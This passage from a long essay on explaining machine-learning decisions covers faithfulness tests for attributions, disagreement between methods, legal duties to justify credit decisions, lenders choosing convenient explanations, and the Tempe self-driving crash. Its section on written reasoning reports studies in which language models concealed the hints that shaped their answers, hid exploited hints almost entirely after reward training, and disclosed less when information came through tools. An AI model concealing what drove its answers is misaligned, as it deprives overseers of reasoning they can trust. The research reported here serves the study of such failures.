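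Stability doesn't guarantee faithfulness either. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture, gives similar results for similar pictures without using the classifier. A plausible explanation can also be unstable. If someone asks a language model twice why the same loan was refused, it might cite the applicant's income the first time and their job history the second, and each answer would be convincing on its own. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against judging the faithfulness of a language model's explanations from a single run.

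A complete explanation names everything that mattered to the decision. If the painted panel and the man's dark coat counted equally against the label "pedestrian", an explanation that mentions only the panel is true but incomplete. An engineer could make the explanation complete by printing every calculation the network performed, but nobody would find the printout convincing or even readable.

### Testing an explanation against the model

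Nobody can look up the true explanation of a neural network's decision, so researchers test explanations indirectly. In a deletion test, they remove parts of an image, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and watch the model's score. The score should fall quickly if the ranking is faithful. In an insertion test, they start from a blurred image and restore the highest-ranked parts first, which should make the score rise quickly if the ranking is faithful.

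*Can Attribution Predict Planning Errors?* (2026) applied both tests to explanations of self-driving planners, the software that chooses a car's path. For one planner, a method called EAGLE scored 0.813 on insertion, where higher is better, and 0.151 on deletion, where lower is better. RISE, an older method that hides random parts of the image, scored worse on both, at 0.652 and 0.424, but took a quarter of the time.

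A picture of a half-erased street looks unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall because the picture is unfamiliar rather than because the missing part was important. Blurring the parts instead of blacking them out makes this less likely. Retraining the model without the deleted features avoids the problem, but then the engineer is testing a different model from the one that made the decision. Deletion can also miss features that can substitute for each other. A car that brakes on either its radar or its camera will still brake if one is removed, so an engineer who removes them one at a time will conclude that neither matters.

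Researchers can also test explanations in cases where they already know what the model uses. If they build the training pictures so that only one object determines the label, an accurate classifier has to use that object, and a faithful explanation has to highlight it. Or they can use a model simple enough to read, such as a short weighted sum, and check whether the explanation identifies the features it uses. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that all the attribution methods they study describe linear models correctly, so passing this second test is weak evidence that a method works on a neural network.

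### Randomisation checks

The best-known test destroys what the model has learned and checks whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the saliency maps before and after. They also trained new networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95 per cent of the labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the right labels.

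Maps based on the plain gradient changed substantially in both checks, as did those from Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions using one of the network's late layers. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same maps however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector. With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative scores lost all correlation with the original almost at once. The outline of a bird was still visible after several rounds of randomisation, though, so someone judging by eye could have mistaken the map for a real explanation.

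Later work weakened the case against guided backpropagation. The standard test images mostly show one centred object, and even an untrained network may respond mainly to that object, so the correct maps for a trained and an untrained network could look alike. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) controlled which object determined the answer by placing two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and training a network to name the one from a particular group of classes. For the trained network, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the espresso, while the maps for an untrained network covered both pictures.

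Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that the check can also give bad explanations high scores. Random noise scores extremely well because two noisy maps don't resemble each other. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of grass, the patch still won't affect the output after the upper layers are randomised, so a faithful map should stay partly the same. In their deletion tests, guided backpropagation did much better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the ranking from the randomisation check.

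Researchers still use the check, but they are less confident about what a failure means. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it as one diagnostic among several, and reports that the maps from one of its new methods barely changed when the network's last three layers were randomised. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls passing the checks necessary but not sufficient. Even "necessary" may be too strong when only the upper layers are random, given Binder and colleagues' argument. A team whose method fails should find out what the randomised network still computes before discarding the method.

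### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome, but hardly any compared the raw scores.

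Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement among six methods on data about criminal defendants, loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the news articles, they compared the 11 words that each method ranked highest. For most pairs of methods, fewer than one word in ten appeared in the same position on both lists. On photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well when they scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, had a correlation of 0.001 when compared pixel by pixel.

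In a separate online study, 25 people looked at pairs of explanations for the same prediction and said which they would rely on if the two disagreed. They chose Kernel SHAP in 67 per cent of its disagreements and gradient times input, a simpler relative of integrated gradients, in 7 per cent. Many based their choice on the method's theory or how recently it was published. Others preferred the explanation that matched their intuition, in effect choosing the more plausible one. Krishna and colleagues also report that, of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, 86 per cent resolved them arbitrarily or didn't know how to. Seven of the 14 had personal rules of thumb, five had no answer and two suggested measuring faithfulness.

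Disagreement doesn't prove that either explanation is false, because the methods may measure different things. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This would spare practitioners some confusion, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, add that several quite different explanations may match a model equally well, in which case measuring the match can't show which one to choose.

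### What attributions cannot tell

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some of the most popular methods may be no better than guessing on the common question of how a model's output would change if one feature moved slightly from its present value. An example is whether an applicant's score would rise, fall or stay the same if their income were slightly higher.

The theorem covers any attribution method with two properties. First, the scores must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues call this completeness, but the term does not mean that the explanation names everything that mattered. Second, if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score must depend only on that feature's function and baseline. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

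The feature also has to vary continuously, and the baseline has to include values outside the small range the question is about. The possible models have to be varied enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with a simple bent line outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this last condition, but linear models do not.

Two hypothetical lending models use only income, with a baseline of £20,000. Both score 0.3 at the baseline and 0.5 for an applicant who earns £40,000, so any method whose attributions sum to the change in score must credit the applicant's income with +0.2. In the first model the score rises steadily with income, so another £1,000 would raise it. In the second it peaks at 0.7 when income is £30,000 and then falls, so another £1,000 would lower it. Nobody can tell from the +0.2 which model the lender is using. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that, under their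 conditions, such a pair exists for every input, every attribution and every two local behaviours someone might want to distinguish.

This is a worst-case result, and the networks people train in practice might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and checked whether attributions showed which way to move a feature and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

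The theorem limits what anyone can infer from the attributions alone, so it does not apply to someone who can run the model. The lender can simply enter £41,000 and read the new score. Bilodeau and colleagues also worked out how many runs a more thorough search needs. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ for each unit of change in the feature, and the engineer wants to know whether it moves by $\varepsilon$ or more anywhere within a distance $\delta$. Running the model on $n$ random values in that range never gives a false alarm, and it finds a real effect with probability

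$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, a 5 per cent change in the feature and a 1 per cent change in the output, each run has a 40 per cent chance of revealing the effect, and five runs are enough to reveal it 92 per cent of the time. The number of runs needed grows quickly when features move together. For ten features, the chance per run drops to about one in ten thousand, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that the engineer would need roughly 20,000 runs.

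For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to counterfactual explanations. The computer has run the model on the altered input and obtained a different decision, so the explanation is true of the model.

### Testing written reasoning

Researchers test the written reasoning of language models mainly by planting a cause for the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint at the answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. When further training rewarded a model for exploiting hints, it used them more, but its reasoning mentioned them less than 2 per cent of the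 time.

Other tests of DeepSeek-R1 gave higher figures. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that it described a cue's influence 59 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent for a DeepSeek model without the same training in reasoning. Young found a rate of 75 per cent for R1, and attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' result to his more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Such rates therefore depend on the test as much as on the model, and anyone who quotes one in an assurance case should explain how the testers obtained it.

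Young tested 12 models with publicly available weights and found that they acknowledged hints at rates from 40 to 90 per cent. The models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key 79 per cent of the time, but a reminder of an answer they had supposedly given earlier only 36 per cent of the time. By a rough keyword count, signs of the hint appeared in about 88 per cent of the reasoning but only 29 per cent of the final answers. If the same holds for lending, an applicant who sees only the final answer will usually miss an influence that the lender could find in the reasoning.

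The hint's location also affects whether a model's reasoning discloses its influence. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models information about a user's preferences, such as their politics, either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call, such as a search of the user's email. When an answer matched the preferences, they checked whether the model's reasoning recorded the decision to tailor it. Every model recorded this decision less often when the information came through a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably make them record it more often. Tests that put the hint in the user's message may therefore overstate how often models that work with tools disclose such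 decisions.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. They took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced it with three dots. In many of their settings the answer changed more than 20 per cent of the time, which means the reasoning had contributed to it. When they sampled each answer 16 times, one small model mentioned a professor's hint at least once in nearly 90 per cent of cases, but extra samples made little difference for less conspicuous hints.

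They are right that an omission is not a falsehood. But an applicant gets one explanation, not sixteen, and an explanation that leaves out the factor that decided the case is little more useful to them than a false one. The failures also occur without artificial hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on standard, unaltered test questions.

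Mayne and colleagues measured something more favourable: whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models cases such as heart patients and job-leavers, and asked other models to predict their answers to similar cases, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

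If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the explanation has removed 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, which gives a score of 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. Explanations by other models, even stronger ones, helped less, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that other models lack. But between 5 and 15 per cent of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. A model's explanations are therefore evidence about it, but an investigator who relied on a single one would sometimes be badly misled.

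A buyer cannot yet look up these rates and compare suppliers. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, and Anthropic and OpenAI measure and report faithfulness differently.

### The argument for readable models

Cynthia Rudin thinks that developers should avoid most of these problems by not using unreadable models for high-stakes decisions. Her argument in *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High-Stakes Decisions* (2018) runs roughly as follows:

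1. A post-hoc explanation can't match the original model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model.
2. It must therefore be wrong about some inputs, and the person relying on it can't tell whether theirs is one of them.
3. This is not good enough when a decision could cost someone their health or liberty.
4. A readable model is its own explanation, and it need not be less accurate.

She concludes that developers should use readable models for such decisions.

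The first premise holds for explanations that stand in for the whole model, but not for narrower claims, such as that the car's score falls to 0.40 without its radar. That claim is incomplete but exactly true, and anyone with access to the model can check it. Rudin's argument is therefore stronger against approximations such as LIME's than against direct tests.

Most of the disagreement is over the fourth premise. In *Interpretability evaluation*, Ward notes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, and quotes Rudin's reply that a necessary trade-off is a myth. Krishna and colleagues' experiments give Rudin some support. Their logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, matched their neural network on the defendants, with both at 84 per cent, and beat it on the loan applicants by 74 per cent to 70. The loan test had only 200 applicants, so the gap is eight people.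 But Krishna and colleagues also say that complex models are often more accurate, and it is hard to see how anyone would write a readable model that recognises pedestrians from raw pixels. If the readable model missed more pedestrians, more people would die, even though its decisions were better explained.

A model can have a readable form and still be too hard for people to follow. Ward and Habli suggest asking whether a person could work out the output from the inputs in a reasonable time. A person could do this for a weighted sum of seven features, but not for one of two thousand. Krishna and colleagues also cite evidence that supposedly readable models can make people worse at noticing mistakes.

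Developers can sometimes make a system readable even when its parts are not. Ward and Habli describe a DeepMind system for eye disease in which one network turns a scan into a map of the tissues and another makes a diagnosis from the map. Clinicians can inspect the map, and they know from the system's design that the diagnosis came from it. They still can't see why the first network produced that map.

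### How much faithfulness each purpose needs

Ward and Habli ask for explanations to be faithful enough for their context. How faithful that is depends largely on whether anyone will check the explanation before acting on it. Developers correcting an error can start from a rough lead, because a false one wastes time but will be exposed when they test the retrained classifier. They can't treat the lack of a lead as reassurance, though, since explanations can miss shortcuts that nobody suspects. A rough lead is also enough for improving performance, where developers use measured results to decide whether to keep a change.

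Discovery can also begin with a rough lead, but a team that suspects the classifier relies on pavements has to change the pavements in many images and measure the effect before reporting this as a finding.

An explanation used to justify a decision to a regulator must be strictly faithful to the system, because the explanation is the evidence and the regulator may be unable to test it. The company could also choose or manipulate an explanation to suit its own interests. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since people may face legal consequences because of it. A loan applicant deciding what to change before applying again also needs a claim that is strictly true of the model, though the claim can be narrow, such as a counterfactual that the lender has run.

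An accident investigator needs an explanation that is strictly faithful and fairly complete. A true statement about the painted panel could still mislead the inquiry if the man's dark coat alone would have made the classifier miss him.

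## Justifying a decision to a regulator

Justifying a decision means showing that it met the required standard, which is different from explaining what produced it. A faithful explanation can show that a decision was indefensible. If a lender proves that its model refused an applicant because of her surname, for example, the regulator knows what happened and has good reason to object.

To justify refusing a loan, a lender needs an argument with roughly these steps:

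1. Certain features of the application caused the refusal.
2. The law permits the lender to use those features, and they are relevant to whether people repay.
3. The process that made those features count, from the choice of training data to the final tests, was sound.
4. The refusal was therefore justified.

A refusal may be justified in this way even if the applicant would have repaid the loan. If a lender refuses people who each have a one-in-five risk of default, about four in five of them would have repaid.

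### Who supplies the premises

An explanation method can show only that certain features caused the refusal. McDermid and colleagues call such explanations descriptive and contrast them with normative explanations, which give good reasons for a decision. A feature gets a large weight because it helped the model produce accurate results in training. Anyone who wants to know why it should count therefore has to ask the people who chose the training data, decided how to measure accuracy and judged the result good enough.

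The lender's lawyers have to show that the law permits the use of the features, and its credit analysts that the features are relevant to repayment. Developers and testers have to show that the process was sound, with records of where the data came from, what they tested and which errors they chose to tolerate.

McDermid and colleagues compare two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient is ready to come off a ventilator. One was right 86.5 per cent of the time and the other 87.1 per cent, so a regulator who saw only the accuracy would have had little reason to prefer either. DeepLIFT attributions showed that the first network gave almost no importance to age, gender or ethnicity, while the second gave more to age and gender. McDermid and colleagues warn against concluding that the first network is less biased, because removing such characteristics from a model rarely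 removes the risk of bias and can even increase it. Age may also be medically relevant. The attributions therefore help the regulator ask whether each network treats these characteristics appropriately, but clinicians have to answer that question.

Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, argues that a legal right to an explanation of a credit decision should be a right to a justification. He compares the lender to a judge, who has to set out the facts, the relevant law and an argument that connects them, but isn't expected to describe which neurons fired or what thoughts passed through their mind during the case. A judge who relies on an expert witness can't simply report that the expert decided, and Górski thinks that a bank relying on a credit score shouldn't be able to simply report that the score decided.

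A lender's written reasons, like a judge's, may not be the real ones. If the model refused an applicant because of her surname, a lawyer could still write a persuasive letter attributing the refusal to her income. The regulator therefore needs evidence of how the model reached its decision as well as good reasons for that decision.

### How closely the explanation must match the model

Zerilli thinks a short explanation is often enough to judge whether an automated decision was justified, even if it does not describe the network's workings. People already judge each other this way. When a council bans tall buildings, residents want to know the two or three considerations that influenced most of its members, and scans of the members' brains would not help them. Zerilli argues that a machine doing a person's job should be held to the same standard unless there is a special reason for a different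 one.

He requires the explanation to treat the system as if it had beliefs and goals, which keeps the explanation brief and understandable. It must also let people predict, much better than by chance, what the system would do with other inputs. For example, a few simple rules about the seriousness of the offence, age, past offences and behaviour might predict the scores of a tool that assesses prisoners for parole. A reader could then work out that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a moderately serious first offence will count as low risk. If one of the rules linked Hispanic heritage with high risk, a prisoner would have grounds to challenge the score without knowing anything else about the network.

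Zerilli accepts that this kind of explanation does not justify a decision by itself. Someone still has to know what counts as fair sentencing or prudent lending. Like McDermid and colleagues, he therefore holds that people must supply the standards. His distinctive claim is that an idealised account of the model is enough, as long as it predicts the model's behaviour.

An explanation that accurately predicts a model's decisions may not show which features the model uses, because features are often correlated. Zerilli cites research in which age and number of previous convictions were enough to predict the results of an American risk tool that used 137 variables. That does not mean the tool ignored the other 135. Suppose a lender's model refuses people because of their postcode, and a rule about low income gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time. The rule predicts well but does not reveal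 the feature that a regulator would object to. The rule and the model give different answers for well-paid people in poor districts, so the regulator should test the explanation on them.

Zerilli also thinks assuming good faith is safe, because the systems he discusses are not sophisticated enough to have deceptive motives. But the lender chooses which explanation to present, and can have such motives.

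### The refused phone contract

European law on explaining decisions deals mainly with explanations owed to the affected person. These rules also matter to regulators, because authorities and courts enforce them and a company must be able to show that it complied.

In the leading case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract for €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. Another court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the EU's highest court what the company had to do in practice.

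The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on Case C-203/22 on 27 February 2025. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied in a way that lets the customer understand which of her personal data it used and how.

The legal commentary *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) explains that the Court based this result partly on the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding it. An explanation therefore has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, even if it is accurate. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would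 have changed the result. A counterfactual explanation gives this kind of information, though the Court did not require one.

The word "actually" mattered in this case because the customer's reported credit score was good, yet the operator had refused her. According to A&O Shearman's *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), the Court held that if the reported result differed from the real profile, the company had to explain how it had produced the real one.

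Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company making this claim must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. A regulator may therefore see more than the customer does. The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally excluded access whenever it would endanger a trade secret. According to the commentary, consumers still have no direct right to learn how credit agencies weigh their data.

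The credit agency owed an explanation, even though the phone operator had made the final decision, because of an earlier ruling. In the 2023 SCHUFA case, the Court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the company receiving the score relies heavily on it. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the ruling did not settle what information the person could demand.

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gave a right to explanation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the regulation mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, a non-binding introductory passage. The Court instead found the right in the binding article on access to personal data.

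The person affected by a decision has a right to learn what the company did, so that they can argue about whether it was acceptable. Guidelines endorsed by the EU's data protection authorities go further towards justification. As Górski reports, they call for the company to disclose the categories of data, why those data are pertinent, how it built the profile, why the profile is relevant and how it used the profile. The reasons for pertinence and relevance bear on whether the features should count, and the description of how the profile was built bears on whether the process was sound.

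Some national courts had required much less. Górski describes rulings in Amsterdam and Austria that required companies to disclose only the general weights of the factors across all cases. These rulings are hard to reconcile with C-203/22, because a general weight does not show how the company used one person's data. For example, income might carry half the weight in general while a poor credit history decided that person's case.

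### The AI Act and the rules for credit and aviation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The deployer, the organisation that used the system, must provide them. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those under point 2, and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a lender can't avoid it just by having an employee approve the output.

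Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, but Article 86 is not in them. A company might still argue that it has no obligation under Article 86 yet, because the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. Article 86 refers to the Annex III list directly, which weakens this argument, but the wording does not rule it out.

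Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. Górski concludes that, for credit scoring, Article 18(8) of the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive applies instead. Whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, that article lets consumers get a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing and its effects on the decision. The directive also limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about a person's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, which must be necessary and proportionate to the loan. A regulator can therefore check the features in an explanation against a legal standard.

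American law requires reasons for a decision rather than an account of the logic behind it. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, known as adverse-action reasons, or tell the applicant how to get them. Saying that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or did not reach the qualifying score is not enough. The duty applies whatever kind of model the lender uses.

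Safety regulators mainly decide whether to approve a system. When McDermid and colleagues match explanations to stakeholders, they list explanations of the data and of the whole model for a regulator approving a system, but none of single predictions. Single decisions become important to the authorities after something has gone wrong.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) separates explainability for developers and investigators from explainability in operation. Engineers can spend days on a detailed account of one output, while a pilot needs a much simpler one in time to act. EASA's 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, would give aviation companies detailed specifications for trustworthy AI.

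### One refused loan

Suppose a European lender scores applications with a weighted sum and approves those that score at least 0.50. The average applicant scores 0.60. One woman scores 0.42, and the lender refuses her. An attribution compares her with the average applicant:

| Feature | Average applicant | This applicant | Effect on her score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €40,000 | €30,000 | −0.10 |
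| Missed payments | 0.5 | 2 | −0.12 |
| Years at current address | 4 | 1 | −0.03 |
| Savings | €5,000 | €12,000 | +0.07 |

The effects add up to −0.18, the difference between her score and the average. Because the model is a weighted sum, these figures describe it exactly, but she might still not understand them. Górski cites studies in which lawyers, who work with facts and arguments, did not know how to interpret the output of LIME and SHAP.

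The lender could put the table into words by telling her that her missed payments counted most against her, followed by her income and short time at her address, and that her savings helped. This explanation comes close to what C-203/22 requires, because it identifies the data and describes how the lender used them. It would also supply the principal reasons that American law requires, but she would not learn how far she was from getting the loan.

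A counterfactual would tell the applicant that with an income of €38,000 she would have scored 0.50, and the lender would have approved the loan. The Court suggested giving information of this kind, but it would not be enough on its own, because she would not find out that the lender had used her payment record, savings and address. She might also conclude that income was her main problem, when the missed payments had lowered her score more. With one missed payment instead of two, she would also have reached 0.50.

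The lender could instead send her a statement of its policy. The lender might say that it considers these four features because each has helped to predict repayment by past customers, and that it lends only when the expected risk of default is below 5 per cent. It could send the same letter to everyone it refuses, so the letter does not explain how the lender used her data. An American lender that gave only this reason would not meet its duty. But of the three statements, only the policy gives any reason why these features should count.

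A regulator can examine that reason. Time at an address may predict repayment, but it is doubtful whether it is a financial or economic circumstance, and using it could disadvantage recent immigrants. If the regulator prohibits its use, the woman's score rises to 0.45, and the lender can still defend the refusal on the other features. Another applicant who had also lived at one address for a year and scored 0.48 would rise to 0.51, so the lender would have refused that person only because of the prohibited feature.

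Even after the lender drops that feature, it has to defend the process by showing that its records of past customers were accurate, that people with a predicted risk of 5 per cent default about that often, and that it had a good reason for its choice of cutoff. Neither the attribution nor the counterfactual provides evidence about any of these points.

### When the lender chooses the explanation

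The lender in this example could truthfully mention income and leave out the missed payments. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom to choose which reasons to give makes post-hoc explanations unsuitable when the parties have opposing interests. Developers debugging their own model want the most informative explanation, but a lender that expects a customer to contest its decision would rather give one that is hard to contest.

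The bank can choose the method, its settings, the comparison group and the counterfactual. Bordt and colleagues applied a common type of model to a standard German credit dataset with 20 features per person and found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each individual.

The bank also chooses the model. Bordt and colleagues trained two similarly accurate models on diabetes data, and the models agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions. Even when both models made the same prediction, their SHAP explanations could be quite different. On the credit data, for a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked with one model also worked with another model that had made the same decision. A bank could therefore pick whichever accurate model gave the more convenient explanations, without making a false statement about that model.

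Explanations can also be deliberately deceptive. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that someone can build a classifier that discriminates by race while its LIME and SHAP explanations look innocuous.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that if society will not allow companies this much discretion, it has to require readable models instead of black boxes for such decisions. That would help, since anyone could check the weights in the loan example. But the lender there used a readable model and could still choose which counterfactual to send. Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but know of no research that has tested this between parties with opposing interests.

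### Explaining in order to question

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, distinguish two cultures in research on explanation. Researchers in the Blue culture want to help customers and patients understand a decision, and they value simplicity and trust. Researchers in the Red culture, named after the teams that attack computer systems to find their weaknesses, help experts find out what is wrong with a model.

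Despite its title, *Explain to Question not to Justify* accepts that explanations serve to justify decisions, but it argues that the field has neglected using them to question models. Because even LIME and SHAP are hard to understand without technical knowledge, it suggests designing explanations for people who can use them to test and repair models. In such explanations, faithfulness matters more than simplicity.

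Someone questioning a model benefits from several explanations, because each may expose a different fault, whereas someone justifying a decision needs only one. Biecek and Samek also recommend comparing models that perform equally well but behave differently. Bordt and colleagues worry about developers' freedom to choose a model, but with this comparison developers can use that freedom to pick the accurate model that discriminates least.

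Rudin wants developers to stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to explanations that mask or excuse a bad model, not to those used to find its faults. They consider looking for faults most necessary when the stakes are high. They would examine readable models in the same way, since a model can be easy to read and still be biased.

They are right that tools for experts suit regulators, who can employ experts and whose job is to find faults. A decision is also easier to justify if people with the skill and motive to discredit the model have tried and failed. But a refused applicant has a legal right to an explanation she can understand, which these tools do not provide. Górski starts from much the same observation, that technical explanations mean little to lay people, and concludes that applicants should get legal reasons instead.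 A regulator could adopt both proposals by questioning the model and requiring the lender to give the applicant its reasons.

### Limiting the lender's choices

A regulator can fix the explanation method before the lender makes any decisions. The regulator could specify the comparison group and require a counterfactual for every feature that could have reversed the decision by itself. The woman would then learn that the lender would have approved her with an income of €38,000, only one missed payment, nine years at her address, or savings of €20,000. The lender could no longer leave out the missed payments. But it could still choose its model with the required method in mind, so this rule removes only some of its freedom.

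Access to the model gives the regulator more protection. Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model on any hypothetical applicant should ignore the lender's explanations and test the decisions directly. She can run it on a set of applicants she has assembled and check whether it approves men and women at the same rate, either overall or among those who later repaid.

An examiner with the source code and training data can also check that the lender implemented its explanation method properly, retrain the model with other settings and produce her own explanations. Górski notes that the AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain source code, and under C-203/22 a company can't withhold trade secrets from the supervisory authority. But these investigations take time and skill that the authority may lack. Bordt and colleagues add that even full access would not establish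 one explanation as the only correct one.

Bordt and colleagues go too far when they call explanations useless to an examiner who can run the model. Suppose she finds that the model approves 60 per cent of men and 45 per cent of women with similar finances. She still has to find out why, and attributions computed by her own staff could help her decide what to investigate. The conflict of interest disappears when the examiner chooses the method and runs it herself. Bordt and colleagues partly concede this by accepting that her tests might resemble explanation methods.

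Independent tests are of little use if the lender gives the examiner a different model from the one it uses on customers. She should therefore take a sample of real applications from the lender's records, run them through the model she received and check that it reproduces the original decisions.

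## Accounting for a decision after an accident

After an accident, people rarely claim that the system made the right decision. The investigator has to establish what the system perceived, predicted and did, and then work out which factors changed the outcome.

### Cause, fault and liability

What caused an accident is a separate question from who was at fault. A person is at fault only if they fell below some standard of conduct, as a driver does by watching a phone. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or bear some other penalty, and it can exist without fault, as when a manufacturer has to pay for harm done by a defective product. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes a responsibility gap, when nobody has settled whether a person or the system caused an accident, and a liability gap, when nobody knows who must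 compensate the injured.

Under the usual test for cause, the but-for test, a factor is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. If the classifier would have recognised the man in front of the bus without the painted panel behind him, the panel was a cause of the miss. A counterfactual explanation applies a similar test to a model's output, but an investigator also has to apply the test to the car's speed, the brakes and the driver.

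The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose the panel and the man's dark coat would each, on its own, have made the classifier miss him. Removing only one would have changed nothing, so the test wrongly implies that neither was a cause. Investigators can catch such cases by removing factors together as well as singly. Some lawyers use a more careful test, under which a factor is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. The panel passes because it was sufficient in combination with the lighting and the classifier, which were not sufficient without it. The coat passes in the same way.

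The but-for test also counts too many things as causes. For example, the man would not have been hit if he had stayed at home. An investigator therefore has to select from a long list of causes, and usually picks those that somebody could or should have changed.

### Tempe, March 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to supervise it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used recorded data to reconstruct what the software had done. The sequence below follows the NTSB's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

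| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer round her |
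| 1.2 | Bicycle | Moving into the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
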